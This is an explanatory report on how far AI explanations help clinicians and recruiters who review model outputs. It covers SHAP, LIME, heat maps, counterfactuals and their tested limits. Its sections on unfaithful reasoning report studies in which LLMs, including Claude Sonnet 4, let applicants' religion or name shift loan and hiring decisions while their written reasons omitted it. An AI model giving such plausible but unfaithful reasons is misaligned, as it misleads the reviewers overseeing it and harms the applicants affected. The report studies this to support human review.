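# Explaining AI outputs to clinicians and staff reviewers: what is possible and what rules can require

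## What does a human reviewer need from an AI's explanation?

An explanation of an AI output is anything shown with it to tell a person why the system produced it or whether to accept it. Hospitals, employers and public agencies use AI systems to estimate risks, rank people and draft decisions. Many of these organizations require a reviewer, who may be a clinician or another staff member, to accept, change or reject the output before it takes effect. Explanations are supposed to help the reviewer judge the output on its merits. Explainable AI, the research field that develops them, has produced many kinds, which differ in what they show and how far a reviewer can trust them.

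In the first of two invented cases, a hospital doctor on an evening shift opens the record of a 71-year-old man who had bowel surgery two days ago. The screen shows a 40% risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A model computed this risk from his vital signs, blood results and history. In the second case, a recruiter has 180 applications for a payroll job. A large language model (LLM), which is trained to predict text and can also answer questions and write out reasons, has ranked the applicants and written a paragraph of reasons for each. The paragraph for the applicant in 34th place mentions a two-year gap in employment.

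### Four tasks

The doctor and the recruiter each have to judge whether the output is right, decide what to do about it, explain the decision to the patient or applicant, and leave a record that others can audit. One explanation rarely serves all four tasks, because each requires different information.

To judge the 40%, the doctor needs to know whether a nurse entered the last temperature correctly, whether the model's inputs included the antibiotics the patient started this morning, and whether its training data included people who had just had surgery, whose pulse and white cell count may be high for other reasons. She would also like to know how often patients with a score of 40% turn out to have sepsis, since this one patient's outcome can't prove the figure wrong. The recruiter can open the CV and check whether the gap exists, but he has no equivalent of a blood culture to show him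 later who the best applicant was.

Even if the doctor accepts the 40%, she still has to choose between taking blood cultures, starting treatment and checking again in an hour. The choice depends on the harm of waiting, the harm of treating needlessly and what the ward can do tonight, much of which the model doesn't cover. *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI* (Mansi, Kim and Riedl, 2026) reports that one doctor wanted to see the cost of each medicine beside the AI's recommendation, to judge whether the patient could afford to stay on it.

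Explaining an output to the person it affects is harder than it looks. Ankolekar (2026), in *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*, describes a radiologist whose software gives a lung nodule an 87% probability of malignancy and marks the parts of the scan that most influenced the result. When her patient asks why the computer thinks it is cancer, she can pass on the conclusion but has no reason to give. The patient's question may also differ from an expert's. In *GFGE* (2026), a paper that tries to unify explanation methods, domain experts ask whether a prediction accords with domain knowledge, while affected people ask why the outcome occurred or what could change it. An applicant who hears that the gap counted against her can dispute it or explain it better next time, but neither will help if the gap had nothing to do with her rank.

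An auditor reviewing a decision a year later needs the inputs as they stood at the time, the model version, the output, any explanation shown on the screen, and a record of what the doctor did and why. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026), a proposal for AI output that people can check, distinguishes operators, who need to decide whether to rely on a claim, challenge it or escalate it, from auditors, who need to know whether they can reconstruct what the system did "without privileged vendor access".

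The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), recognises some of these differences. Its *What goes into an explanation?* distinguishes between people affected by a decision, staff who must relay information to them, and auditors or external reviewers, each of whom may need a different level of detail. The page is part of *Explaining decisions made with AI*, guidance from the ICO and The Alan Turing Institute that has been under review since a new data law passed in June 2025.

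### Why a model contains no list of reasons

Like most modern models, the sepsis model does not store reasons for its outputs that an explanation could simply retrieve.

A neural network, the most common type, is a very long calculation that contains adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes the patient's data as numbers, multiplies each by a parameter, adds up the products, applies a simple function to the sum, and passes the results to another round of the same operations. After many rounds, it produces one number, in this case 0.40. Training, not a person, sets the parameters. It starts with random ones, runs the calculation on past patients whose outcomes the hospital already knows, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the answer less wrong. It repeats this many times.

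LLMs learn to predict the next word in text that has been converted into numbers. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025), they can have billions or even trillions of parameters, and training repeats this prediction trillions of times.

Training adjusts the parameters only to improve the output, so it may well produce numbers that predict well but that no person can follow. The first round of calculation mixes the pulse with temperature, age and all the other inputs, and later rounds mix the results again. The effect of a pulse of 110 therefore depends on all the other values, and no single part of the network contains the pulse's contribution. Researchers can read every parameter and record every intermediate result, but Quanta Magazine writes that "all these numbers don't add up to an explanation".

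A readable model is one simple enough for a person to follow its whole calculation. A score that gives one point for a fast pulse, one for fever and two for low blood pressure is readable, and its calculation is also the list of reasons for the result. A much larger model needs a separate step to produce that list, and that step can go wrong even when the prediction is right.

Researchers distinguish explanations built into a model from post hoc explanations, which are added afterwards. They also distinguish explanations of a single case from explanations of a whole model. For example, "Falling blood pressure contributed most to this man's score" explains a single case. A statement about the whole model, such as "Across all patients, blood pressure matters most", may be false for this man, but a reviewer who has only that statement can easily read it as an explanation of his score.

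### Faithful and plausible

An explanation added to an AI's output is a claim about the model, so it can be false. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two properties that people often confuse. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model arrived at its output, and plausible if people find it convincing. Neither property guarantees the other. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the reader believes and acts on it. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

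*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from lending. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 LLM, pairs of loan applications with identical finances that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. In one pair, the model rejected one application and approved the other without mentioning religion in its written reasoning. It cited the same debt-to-income ratio both times, treating it as an insurmountable concern in the rejection and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the approval. Either explanation would satisfy a loan officer who saw it alone. Over 2,500 applications, the model approved those from members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and where the decision flipped, it cited religion in 12.4% of its responses.

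The same experiment tested seven LLMs from 2025 on hiring, using 1,336 pairings of a résumé and a job description. In several models, changing a cue to the applicant's gender or ethnicity, such as a first name, shifted the rate of interview offers by roughly three to five percentage points, though the cue seldom appeared as a reason in those models' explanations. The shifts mostly favoured women and applicants with names associated with Black Americans. Arcuschin and colleagues call any systematic shift of this kind a "bias", whether or not it is fair. The average effect is small, but the recruiter with 180 paragraphs in front of him cannot tell which applicants it affected.

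An explanation can also be faithful but unconvincing. A complete printout of the sepsis model's arithmetic would be perfectly faithful and would convince nobody. Or suppose the score rose mainly because someone had ordered a blood test at three in the morning. A doctor might dismiss a short, faithful explanation of this as absurd, but it would be worth knowing, because the model would be responding to a colleague's worry rather than a sign of infection.

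Reviewers cannot detect unfaithfulness by reading carefully. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation would not need it, so human approval measures only plausibility. Researchers have to test faithfulness indirectly, for example by removing the words an explanation marks as important and checking whether the output changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, still treats validating faithfulness as an open problem, because tests rest on different assumptions and results vary across tasks and models. Explanations that developers describe as built in call for the same caution. Attention weights, which record how strongly a language model draws on each word, were accepted as a built-in explanation until several research groups cast doubt on them in 2019. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore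 want a graded measure that would let people call a method faithful enough for a given use.

How much faithfulness matters depends on the task. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. The highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answer, but users would catch more errors with them than without them. So an unfaithful explanation can in principle help someone judge an output. It can't be used to tell an applicant why she ranked 34th, or as a record that an auditor will read as an account of what happened.

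### The kinds of explanation

A reviewer may meet any of the following, often several on one screen:

- An importance score is a number for how much one input, such as the pulse, contributed to the output, and methods such as SHAP and LIME compute it after the model has run.
- A heat map is a coloured overlay that marks the regions of an image which most influenced the output.
- Similar cases are past patients or applicants whose data resemble the present one, usually with what became of them.
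- A counterfactual explanation states what change in the input would have changed the output, for instance that without the employment gap the applicant would have ranked 12th.
- Stated reasons are the account that an LLM writes of why it gave its answer, like the recruiter's paragraphs.
- Sources are the guidelines, articles or passages of a record to which an output refers, so that the reviewer can look them up.
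- A confidence figure expresses how likely the output is to be right, as a percentage, a range or a grade.
- Documents about the model describe its training data, its tested performance and its intended use, and are the same for every case.

Only the last kind inherently describes the model as a whole. Importance scores can describe one case or an average over many, and the screen does not always show which.

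### What clinicians ask for

Interview studies suggest that clinicians want documents about the model more than the calculation behind one score. For *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2026), Mingels, Piehl and colleagues interviewed 8 clinicians and 8 AI experts in the Netherlands between August and November 2024. The clinicians all worked in academic medical centres or a specialised institute, and the experts built AI for health care or brought it into use. Everyone commented on three documents about an example model: a Model Card, which developers write for one another; Model Facts, a short sheet for clinicians in the style of a drug label; and a form based on TRIPOD-AI, a checklist for academic papers.

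Most of all, the clinicians wanted to compare their patient with the patients in the training data. They asked where those patients came from, how many there were and whom the developers had left out. They also wanted performance figures that were relevant to their decisions. Developers often report the AUC, a single number for how well a model ranks patients with a condition above those without it. One clinician objected that a model with an AUC of 0.88 is still poor if its balance between missed cases and false alarms does not suit the question. The clinicians also asked for specific warnings about misuse, but disagreed about pop-ups, which some expected colleagues to ignore. They wanted the information inside the software they already use, with a brief version first and more on request. Participants liked the first page of Model Facts best, but it lacked the details of the training population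 that they had called essential.

*Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (Mingels, Piehl and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses the same 16 interviews, so it adds interpretation but no new participants. On this reading, the clinicians cared more about how to interpret an output and act on it than about how the model works internally. They wanted to know its limits and how much weight to give it against their own judgment. Several had got a feel for a tool by changing its inputs. One described entering an age of 70 for a vigorous 80-year-old to see how a fitter patient would fare. This is an improvised counterfactual explanation, and it is risky because the answer applies to a 70-year-old with the same results, and nobody has checked that it holds for a fit 80-year-old. The researchers also question their first paper's premise that more and better information would by itself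 lead to safe use. Most of the clinicians felt unable to assess a system independently and relied on developers and review boards to have done so.

Intensive-care staff in Australia gave similar answers. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses about a model that warns of a patient's deterioration up to eight hours ahead. Some thought explanations were most useful in complex cases and for junior staff. Ten of the 14 wanted information they could act on, such as the trend in a patient's breathing rate, and six wanted an indication of the system's certainty. Six said they would trust accurate alerts more than accurate explanations. When two methods gave different reasons for the same alert, participants were largely untroubled because they would examine the patient anyway. However, the alert was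 correct in both test scenarios, so the interviews provide little evidence of how staff would respond to the wrong alerts that reviewers are there to catch.

Clinicians also ask for reasons. In *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI* (2025), 9 of 20 said they would have more confidence in a recommendation, especially an unfamiliar one, if the tool explained the rationale, and they thought it would help them talk to the patient. But one of them described the rationale as a clinical argument, weighing the risk of bleeding on a particular antidepressant against the cardiovascular risks of the alternative. A faithful report of a model's calculation might not contain such an argument.

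The doctors and teachers in the study by Mansi and colleagues most often mentioned material from outside the model, such as practice guidelines, research databases and state teaching standards. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026) found a similar preference among the general public in a survey that asked each participant to pick the three features that would be most useful with an AI answer to a low-stakes question. Among ordinary users, 72% picked sources, compared with 55% of policymakers and 48% of people who build AI systems.

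These are small studies of volunteers, and they record what people think would help them. Mingels and colleagues add that many of their clinicians seemed to know too little about AI to say fully what they needed. None of the interviewers spoke to recruiters. The closest equivalent is the five teachers Mansi and colleagues asked about an AI system that assigns students to computer science courses. One teacher who saw an accuracy of 95% wondered "what happens to the other 5% that are not correct?" and whether those students would have the information to get the mistake corrected.

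## What do importance scores and heat maps tell a reviewer about a model?

Below the 40% on the sepsis screen, the doctor might see a small bar chart showing fever at +15 and low blood pressure at +20. The chart seems to explain why the risk is high, and she might well assume that the risk would be 25% without the fever. Whether she is right depends on how the software computed the bars.

### How SHAP divides up a prediction

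Charts like this often come from SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. It treats the inputs as the players and the gap between this patient's output and a base value as the payout. The base value is the output we would expect if we knew nothing about the patient.

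Suppose the sepsis model uses only two signs, fever and low blood pressure. The table gives the risk that two possible models, A and B, would compute.

| Signs present | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5% | 5% |
| Fever only | 10% | 20% |
| Low blood pressure only | 15% | 25% |
| Both | 40% | 40% |

For Model A, the software starts at 5% and adds the signs one at a time, in every possible order. If fever comes first, it adds 5 points and low blood pressure then adds 30. If low blood pressure comes first, it adds 10 and fever then adds 25. Fever's score is the average of 5 and 25, which is 15. The score for low blood pressure is the average of 30 and 10, which is 20. The two scores add up to 35 points, the difference between 5% and 40%.

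For any number of inputs, the formula is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the score of input i, and n is the number of inputs. The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of inputs in that set. v(S) is the model's output when only the inputs in S are available, so the bracket on the right is the change in output from adding i. The bracket on the left is the share of all orderings in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. With two inputs, each share is one half. With 20 inputs there are about a million possible sets, so the software usually estimates the scores from a sample.

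Lundberg and Lee showed that only this division meets three conditions: the scores must add up to the output, an absent input must score zero, and an input's score must not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes more. These conditions make the division fair in a defined sense, but they do not ensure that a score predicts what would happen if the input changed.

Model B's fever score is also 15 and its pressure score is also 20, so the doctor would see exactly the same chart. But if the nurse typed the temperature wrongly and the man has no fever, the risk falls to 15% under Model A and 25% under Model B. Subtracting the fever score from 40 gives the right answer only for Model B.

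The cause is an interaction. In Model A, fever alone adds 5 points and low blood pressure alone adds 10, which together would bring the risk to only 20%. The other 20 points appear only when both signs are present. SHAP splits those points equally between the two signs, but the chart doesn't show this split.

### What it means to remove an input

A trained model normally needs a value for every input, so the software can't leave the temperature out. It has to substitute another value, and the values it draws from are called the baseline.

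Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the average output over cases that share the known values. That is hard to compute, so they also offer two shortcuts. One takes the missing values from other patients as if all inputs were independent. A cruder one fills in each missing value with that input's average. The independence shortcut can create impossible patients, for instance by joining one man's systolic pressure of 85 to another's diastolic pressure of 95. The model was not trained on any such patient, so its output for him may be meaningless. The exact definition avoids this problem, but it can give a score to an input the model ignores. If fever raises the model's output and fast breathing usually goes with fever, then knowing that a patient is breathing fast raises the expected output, so breathing rate gets a score even if the model doesn't use it.

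The choice of baseline can change the whole chart. The scores of 15 and 20 compare the patient with someone who has neither sign. If the developer had instead used a typical intensive-care patient, with low blood pressure and no fever, Model A's base value would be 15%, fever would score +25, and low blood pressure would score 0 because the baseline patient has it too. Both charts are correct for the same man and the same 40%, but a doctor who doesn't know the baseline may read the second as evidence that his blood pressure is of no concern.

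### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) works without access to the inside of a model. It makes many altered copies of a case, runs the model on each, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, with copies that resemble the original counting for more. The weights in the sum are the importance scores.

For an image, the software divides the picture into patches of similar pixels and makes each copy by blanking out some of the patches. The baseline problem arises again here, because someone has to choose what fills the blanks. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, used 1,000 altered copies of each chest X-ray and set the blanked patches to zero. Lundberg and Lee instead describe filling each blank with the average of its neighbours.

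LIME's scores also depend on how much extra weight it gives to copies that are more like the patient. Fitting a sum to Model A's four results with equal weight gives fever +15 and low blood pressure +20, the same as SHAP, but the sum comes to only 35% for this patient. If the copy with neither sign gets almost no weight, the scores become +25 and +30, which are the falls the doctor would see on removing each sign. Model B's scores stay at +15 and +20 whatever the weighting. LIME with this weighting can therefore distinguish the two models, which SHAP cannot do, but only for a reader who knows how the developer set it up. Lundberg and Lee criticised LIME's usual weighting as a rule of thumb, and worked out the weighting that would turn its scores into Shapley values.

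### Grad-CAM

Importance scores for a scan usually appear as a heat map. One of the most common methods is Grad-CAM (Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping), designed for convolutional networks, which detect small visual patterns in an image.

One of the two networks that Chapagai and colleagues trained, a DenseNet-121, reduces an X-ray of 320 by 320 pixels to 1,024 grids of 10 by 10 cells. Each grid records how strongly one learned pattern appears in each part of the image. To explain a finding such as an enlarged heart, Grad-CAM calculates how much slightly increasing the values in each grid would raise the score for that finding. It multiplies each grid by that amount, adds the grids together cell by cell and sets any negative totals to zero. The software then stretches the resulting 10 by 10 grid over the X-ray as a coloured heat map.

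Each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels, so the smooth contours on the screen come from stretching the grid to fit the image. Negative totals have been removed, so the map doesn't show evidence against the finding. A warm patch over the heart marks a location but doesn't show what the network responded to there, which could be the heart's outline, a pacemaker or the texture of the image.

In networks that end the way this one does, the values in the Grad-CAM map before clipping add up to the model's score for the finding, apart from a constant. Grad-CAM is therefore faithful here in the narrow sense that it spreads the model's own score over the picture, so a reviewer can't use it as an independent check on that score.

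### Similar cases and counterfactual explanations

To find similar cases, software commonly takes the list of numbers that a network computes for an image just before its final step. It compares this list with the lists for archived images and displays the closest matches, with their diagnoses if the archive holds them. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) found that several studies linked explanations by example to better results for clinicians. This may be because the reviewer can inspect real cases. But the matches explain the model only indirectly. Most networks don't look up past cases when they compute an output, and the display doesn't show which features made two images count as alike. If the software measures similarity in some other way, such as by age and diagnosis code, the matches may be useful but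 are unrelated to the model's calculation.

To find a counterfactual explanation, the software changes the inputs, reruns the model, and looks for the smallest change that produces a different decision. Developers can exclude changes that make no sense, such as a lower age. Suppose an alert sounds at 30% risk. Model A then has two counterfactuals for our patient, because removing the fever lowers the risk to 15% and restoring the blood pressure lowers it to 10%. Both are true, so the screen may show either, and a reviewer who sees one may not suspect that the other exists.

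A counterfactual is reliable about the model in a way that a bar chart of importance scores is not, because the software has run the model on the altered case. Some methods take a shortcut; *Generating Counterfactual and Contrastive Explanations using SHAP* (2019), for example, uses Shapley values to decide which factors work for or against a classification. The altered case still needs its own run, because two models can have equal scores and still give different results, as Models A and B do.

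Even then, a counterfactual doesn't reliably show what would help the patient. Paracetamol would lower his temperature and therefore the model's output, but it would not treat an infection.

### Maps that barely change when the model does

If a heat map explains a model, it should change when the model's learned parameters are replaced with random ones. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this on image classifiers of the time in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They randomised the parameters layer by layer, from the output backwards, and compared the maps before and after. In another test, they shuffled the labels on the training images, so that the labels had no real relationship to the images, and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

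Two methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, produced nearly the same maps no matter how much of the network the researchers scrambled. With Integrated Gradients, a method that adds up the model's sensitivity along a path from a blank image to the real one, the outline of a bird remained visible after several layers had been scrambled. Adebayo and colleagues found that such maps looked strikingly like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without using a trained model. A viewer who sees the outline of the bird, or of a lung, takes it as a sign that the model has found the right thing.

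Plain Grad-CAM and the simple gradient map passed both tests, so this work does not discredit heat maps in general, though people sometimes cite it as if it did. The results for the other methods also depend partly on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures built to contain several objects, so that models trained for different tasks had to rely on different parts of the same picture. Guided Backpropagation passed on these pictures.

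Tests on newer networks have given mixed results too. Chapagai and colleagues scrambled the final layer of their DenseNet and of a vision transformer, a newer design that processes an image as a sequence of patches. The correlation between old and new Grad-CAM maps dropped to 0.03 and −0.13, so both models passed. *Classification of Foot-and-Mouth and Lumpy Skin Disease in Cattle*, published in 2026, tested LeGrad, another mapping method. Scrambling the last block of the network changed the diagnosis in between a third and two thirds of images, but the maps still correlated with the originals at more than 0.93, so a vet would see almost the same map beside two different diagnoses.

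Passing the test shows only that a map depends on what the model learned. The map may still mark the wrong place, and a reviewer may be unable to learn anything from it about a particular output.

### Heat maps against radiologists' markings

In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021) compared heat maps with the areas radiologists marked. They applied seven heat map methods to networks that detect ten findings, such as fluid around the lung. Two radiologists outlined each finding as the reference, and three others outlined it again to show how closely experts agree.

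Grad-CAM did best of the seven but still did worse than the second group of radiologists. Its average overlap with the reference was 26.6% lower than theirs in the preprint, revised to 24.0% in the 2022 journal version. On a more lenient test, which required only that the hottest point fall inside the outline, it scored 29.4% lower in the preprint. The gap was wider for findings that were small, had complex shapes or appeared in several places, and widest for lung lesions, where a reviewer might most want help. Grad-CAM had higher overlap than the radiologists on two findings, atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material).

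Overlap may be poor because the map wrongly shows what the model used, or because the model did use something other than the finding. Saporta and colleagues could not tell which explained their results. Their networks detected tubes, pacemakers and other devices very well, with an AUC of 0.969, but the hottest point fell on the device in only 36% of cases. The maps may have been wrong, or the networks may have used other parts of the image to recognise patients who were likely to have a device. A radiologist who sees heat in an odd place faces the same ambiguity.

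### When methods disagree

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the results conflicted. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

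The researchers then measured agreement among six methods, including LIME and SHAP, on models trained with four datasets. On a set of defendants' records with only seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in partly opposite orders for at least some people. On news articles, where every word is an input, most pairs placed fewer than a tenth of the top words in the same position. On photographs, LIME and SHAP agreed closely when they scored the same large patches, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but two methods that scored single pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

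In a follow-up survey, Krishna and colleagues asked practitioners which of two conflicting explanations they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as a favourite method, or didn't know how to choose.

Explanation methods still disagreed on X-ray models in 2026. On Chapagai and colleagues' DenseNet, Grad-CAM and SHAP largely agreed on how concentrated the evidence was in the chest, while LIME often differed from both. On their transformer, LIME and SHAP agreed with each other and Grad-CAM differed. So a hospital can't choose one dependable method and use it for every model.

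Explanations can disagree even when all the software is working correctly. Fever scored +15 with SHAP and +25 with a tightly focused LIME because the two calculations measure different things. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for radiologists, warns against settling a large conflict by choosing the map that matches one's own impression, because the map then only confirms that impression and no longer tests it. The review advises readers to consult the validation data, report the conflict to the vendor and judge the scan independently. This advice is sound, but in effect it sets the explanations aside for that case.

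### Can a heat map warn that an output is wrong?

Reviewers need a sign when a particular output may be wrong, and Chapagai and colleagues tested whether heat maps provide one. They trained their two networks on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and tested them on 25,554 other X-rays from the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. Depending on the site and the network, between 47% and 66% of the findings the networks flagged were false alarms according to the reference labels.

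For each flagged finding, the researchers computed how strongly the map was concentrated on the chest rather than the margins of the image. If maps exposed errors, correct flags should have had more concentrated maps than wrong ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation of correct flags from wrong ones, the DenseNet's maps scored 0.48 and the transformer's 0.52 at the NIH. The networks' own confidence scored 0.65 and 0.66, which is modest but clearly better.

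In Hanoi, the DenseNet's maps did carry some information, scoring 0.62. More concentrated maps went with fewer errors there, whereas at the NIH they had gone with slightly more, once the researchers adjusted for confidence. An error detector that used the maps and had been tuned at the NIH therefore did worse in Hanoi than one without them. Keeping only the more confident half of the DenseNet's flags in Hanoi cut the share of false ones from 57% to 42%, while keeping the half with the most concentrated maps cut it to 50%.

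False alarms came with convincing maps because the misleading evidence was in the chest, where it would also be in a sick patient. The network raises a confident false alarm when it picks up what looks like strong evidence of a disease that isn't there. Fewer than 3% of the DenseNet's flags had maps less concentrated on the chest than a uniform map would have been, so a radiologist looking for heat in implausible places would seldom have found any.

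The study tested only one property of the maps, and a radiologist might notice others, such as heat on the wrong lung. It did not involve any readers, so it did not test whether clinicians decide better with heat maps. Both network designs date from before 2025, though the researchers trained them afresh.

### Heat maps for models that answer in words

Newer medical systems often use vision-language models, which are LLMs that also accept images and answer questions about them in words. Developers can draw heat maps from these models' attention weights, which cover parts of the image as well as words.

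*Attention Without Grounding* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) tested such maps by dividing each chest X-ray into 256 squares, greying them out one at a time and recording how far the model's answer shifted. For three versions of MedGemma, Google's medical model, the attention map was almost unrelated to how much each square affected the answer. The correlation was between −0.05 and −0.17 on one dataset and about +0.06 on another. For another model, LLaVA-RAD, the correlation was slightly positive, but that model gave the same answer 99.1% of the time without any image, so the image had little influence for a heat map to explain.

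The same paper reports that no map from these models placed more than 22% of its heat inside the radiologists' outlines. But the outlines are small and heat maps are blurry, and one of the conventional X-ray classifiers that the researchers used as a positive control reached only 21%. The results from greying out squares are therefore stronger evidence.

Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, addressed the ambiguity in Saporta and colleagues' study by keeping only cases in which they could establish what the model had used. The model first had to answer correctly whether a finding was present. Its answer then had to flip when an image editor removed the finding from the X-ray, and stay the same when the editor altered the rest of the image. In the 3,940 cases that remained, across six openly available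 models, the marked region drove the answer, so a faithful heat map should have pointed to it.

None of the 11 existing methods did so consistently. On one of the three datasets, the best scored 39% on a measure of overlap with a maximum of 100%. Its boxes covered nearly all of the true region, but also a large area outside it. On the dataset with the smallest regions, no existing method exceeded 14%. The researchers' own method, MedFocus, blanks out named anatomical parts, such as the left lung or the heart, and measures how much less likely the model's answer becomes. It scored 54% on the first dataset but only 15% on the second. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026), which included tests on chest X-rays, reports that using larger models does not reliably solve the problem either.

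Ablation tests also have weaknesses. X-rays don't normally contain grey squares, so the model may react to the square itself rather than to the loss of what it covers. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, notes that a fixed filler can distort results. For transformers, it recommends making the model skip the hidden patches, which few medical researchers do yet. Sadanandan and Behzadan used grey squares, but when they tried other fillers with MedGemma, they found no positive correlation.

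### An impossibility theorem

Better software might improve some of these results, but one limit is mathematical. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) proves that scores like SHAP's can be no better than a coin toss for predicting how a model will respond to a change.

The theorem covers any method whose scores are complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Scores are complete if they add up to the difference between the output and the average output over the baseline. They are linear if, when a model simply adds up separate effects of its inputs, each input's score depends only on that input's effect. The theorem also assumes that the baseline includes some values well away from the patient's own, and that the model is flexible enough to behave one way near the patient and another way further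 off. Neural networks of ordinary size are flexible enough.

A model with a single input shows why the result holds. Suppose two models use only temperature, and both assign a risk of 40% to a patient at 39 °C and an average risk of 10% to the baseline patients. Completeness requires the temperature score to be +30 percentage points in both. But one model's output may rise to 50% at 39.5 °C while the other's falls to 30%. However a model behaves around 39 °C, its outputs at 36 or 37 °C can be chosen to make the average 10%. The score combines the model's behaviour near the patient's temperature with its behaviour far from it, and the user can't separate the two.

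The general result covers any two behaviours that a user might want to tell apart, such as "a higher value raises the output" and "a higher value lowers it". Suppose a rule decides between them from the scores alone and detects one behaviour at least 80% of the time in every model that has it. For some model with the other behaviour, the rule will then raise a false alarm at least 80% of the time, so it does no better than guessing without the scores.

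A positive importance score does not guarantee that raising the input would raise the model's output, so an applicant can't safely take it as advice on what to change. An auditor also can't use a score of zero to rule out that a model relies on age or a hospital's watermark, because the model may still use an input that scores zero.

The theorem describes the worst case, so the scores might work better on real models. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained small networks on five tabular and three image datasets, then used the scores to predict which way changing an input would move the output and whether the output was sensitive to that input. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. LIME and simple gradients, which the theorem doesn't cover, did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but on images every method was close to guessing.

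SHAP scores still show exactly how a model behaves if it only adds up weighted inputs, and the gradient still gives the correct effect of a sufficiently small change in one input. To find out what any change would do, someone can make it and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that repeated runs can settle such questions to any desired reliability, provided the output can't jump too abruptly. In their example of ten pixels that might form a watermark, catching more than 90% of the models that respond to it takes about 20,000 runs, while the doctor's question about the fever takes only one.

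### Finding faults in a model

Defenders of these methods reply that they are most useful before a model enters clinical use. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* lists faults that can be missed when looking only at accuracy figures. Some models for pneumonia and COVID-19 relied on signs that an X-ray came from a portable machine, which staff use for patients too ill to move. Models for a collapsed lung relied on the chest drain that doctors insert to treat it, and a model that does this will miss the untreated patients who need the alert. Mammography models learned the look of one manufacturer's images and did worse on equipment from others. Developers can find such faults when heat maps repeatedly highlight the drain or the corner where a machine prints its label.

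This is consistent with the theorem. A developer can treat a suspicious map as a lead, then establish whether the fault is real by covering the label in a thousand images and counting how many outputs change. A developer can also average SHAP scores over many patients to find inputs to test in the same way. If a lead proves false, the developer has lost only some computing time.

A set of unremarkable maps does not show that a model is free of such faults. Adebayo and colleagues point out that a method can't help anyone debug a model if its maps barely change when the model is scrambled. Bilodeau and colleagues found that image methods were close to guessing when used to decide whether an output depends on a given pixel.

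Unlike a developer, a reviewer can't investigate what an explanation suggests, because she has one case, a few minutes and usually no way to rerun the model. A screen that let the doctor delete the doubtful temperature and see the risk drop to 15% would show her how much the estimate depended on that reading, which she had tried to work out from the bar chart.

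## Are the reasons a language model gives the reasons it used?

The recruiter's LLM ranked his 180 applicants and wrote a paragraph about each. The paragraph about the applicant ranked 34th mentions her two-year employment gap and reads like an account of how the LLM arrived at her rank. The LLM produced both the rank and the paragraph by predicting likely text. It learned from many human justifications, so it can write a convincing one whether or not the gap affected the rank.

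Asking the model whether the gap mattered would only produce more text of the same kind, so researchers change the input instead. In one test, they add a hint that changes the answer and check whether the stated reasons mention it. In another, they change or remove facts in the question and check whether the facts that affect the answer are the ones the model cites.

### Reasons before and after the answer

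An LLM writes roughly a word at a time and computes each word from all the text so far, including its own. If the recruiter's software has the model write the rank before the reasons, the reasons cannot have influenced the rank. They may still explain it correctly, because the model works from the same CV both times. But the model also computes the reasons from the rank it has already written, so after writing "34th of 180" it is likely to argue for that position.

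A chain of thought comes before the answer and can therefore shape it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a right-angled triangle with short sides of 5 and 12 cm. A model that writes out its steps gets 13 cm for the third side, then adds the three lengths to get a perimeter of 30 cm. The 13 is already in the text, so the model can use it to calculate the perimeter. Writing out steps often improves results on hard problems.

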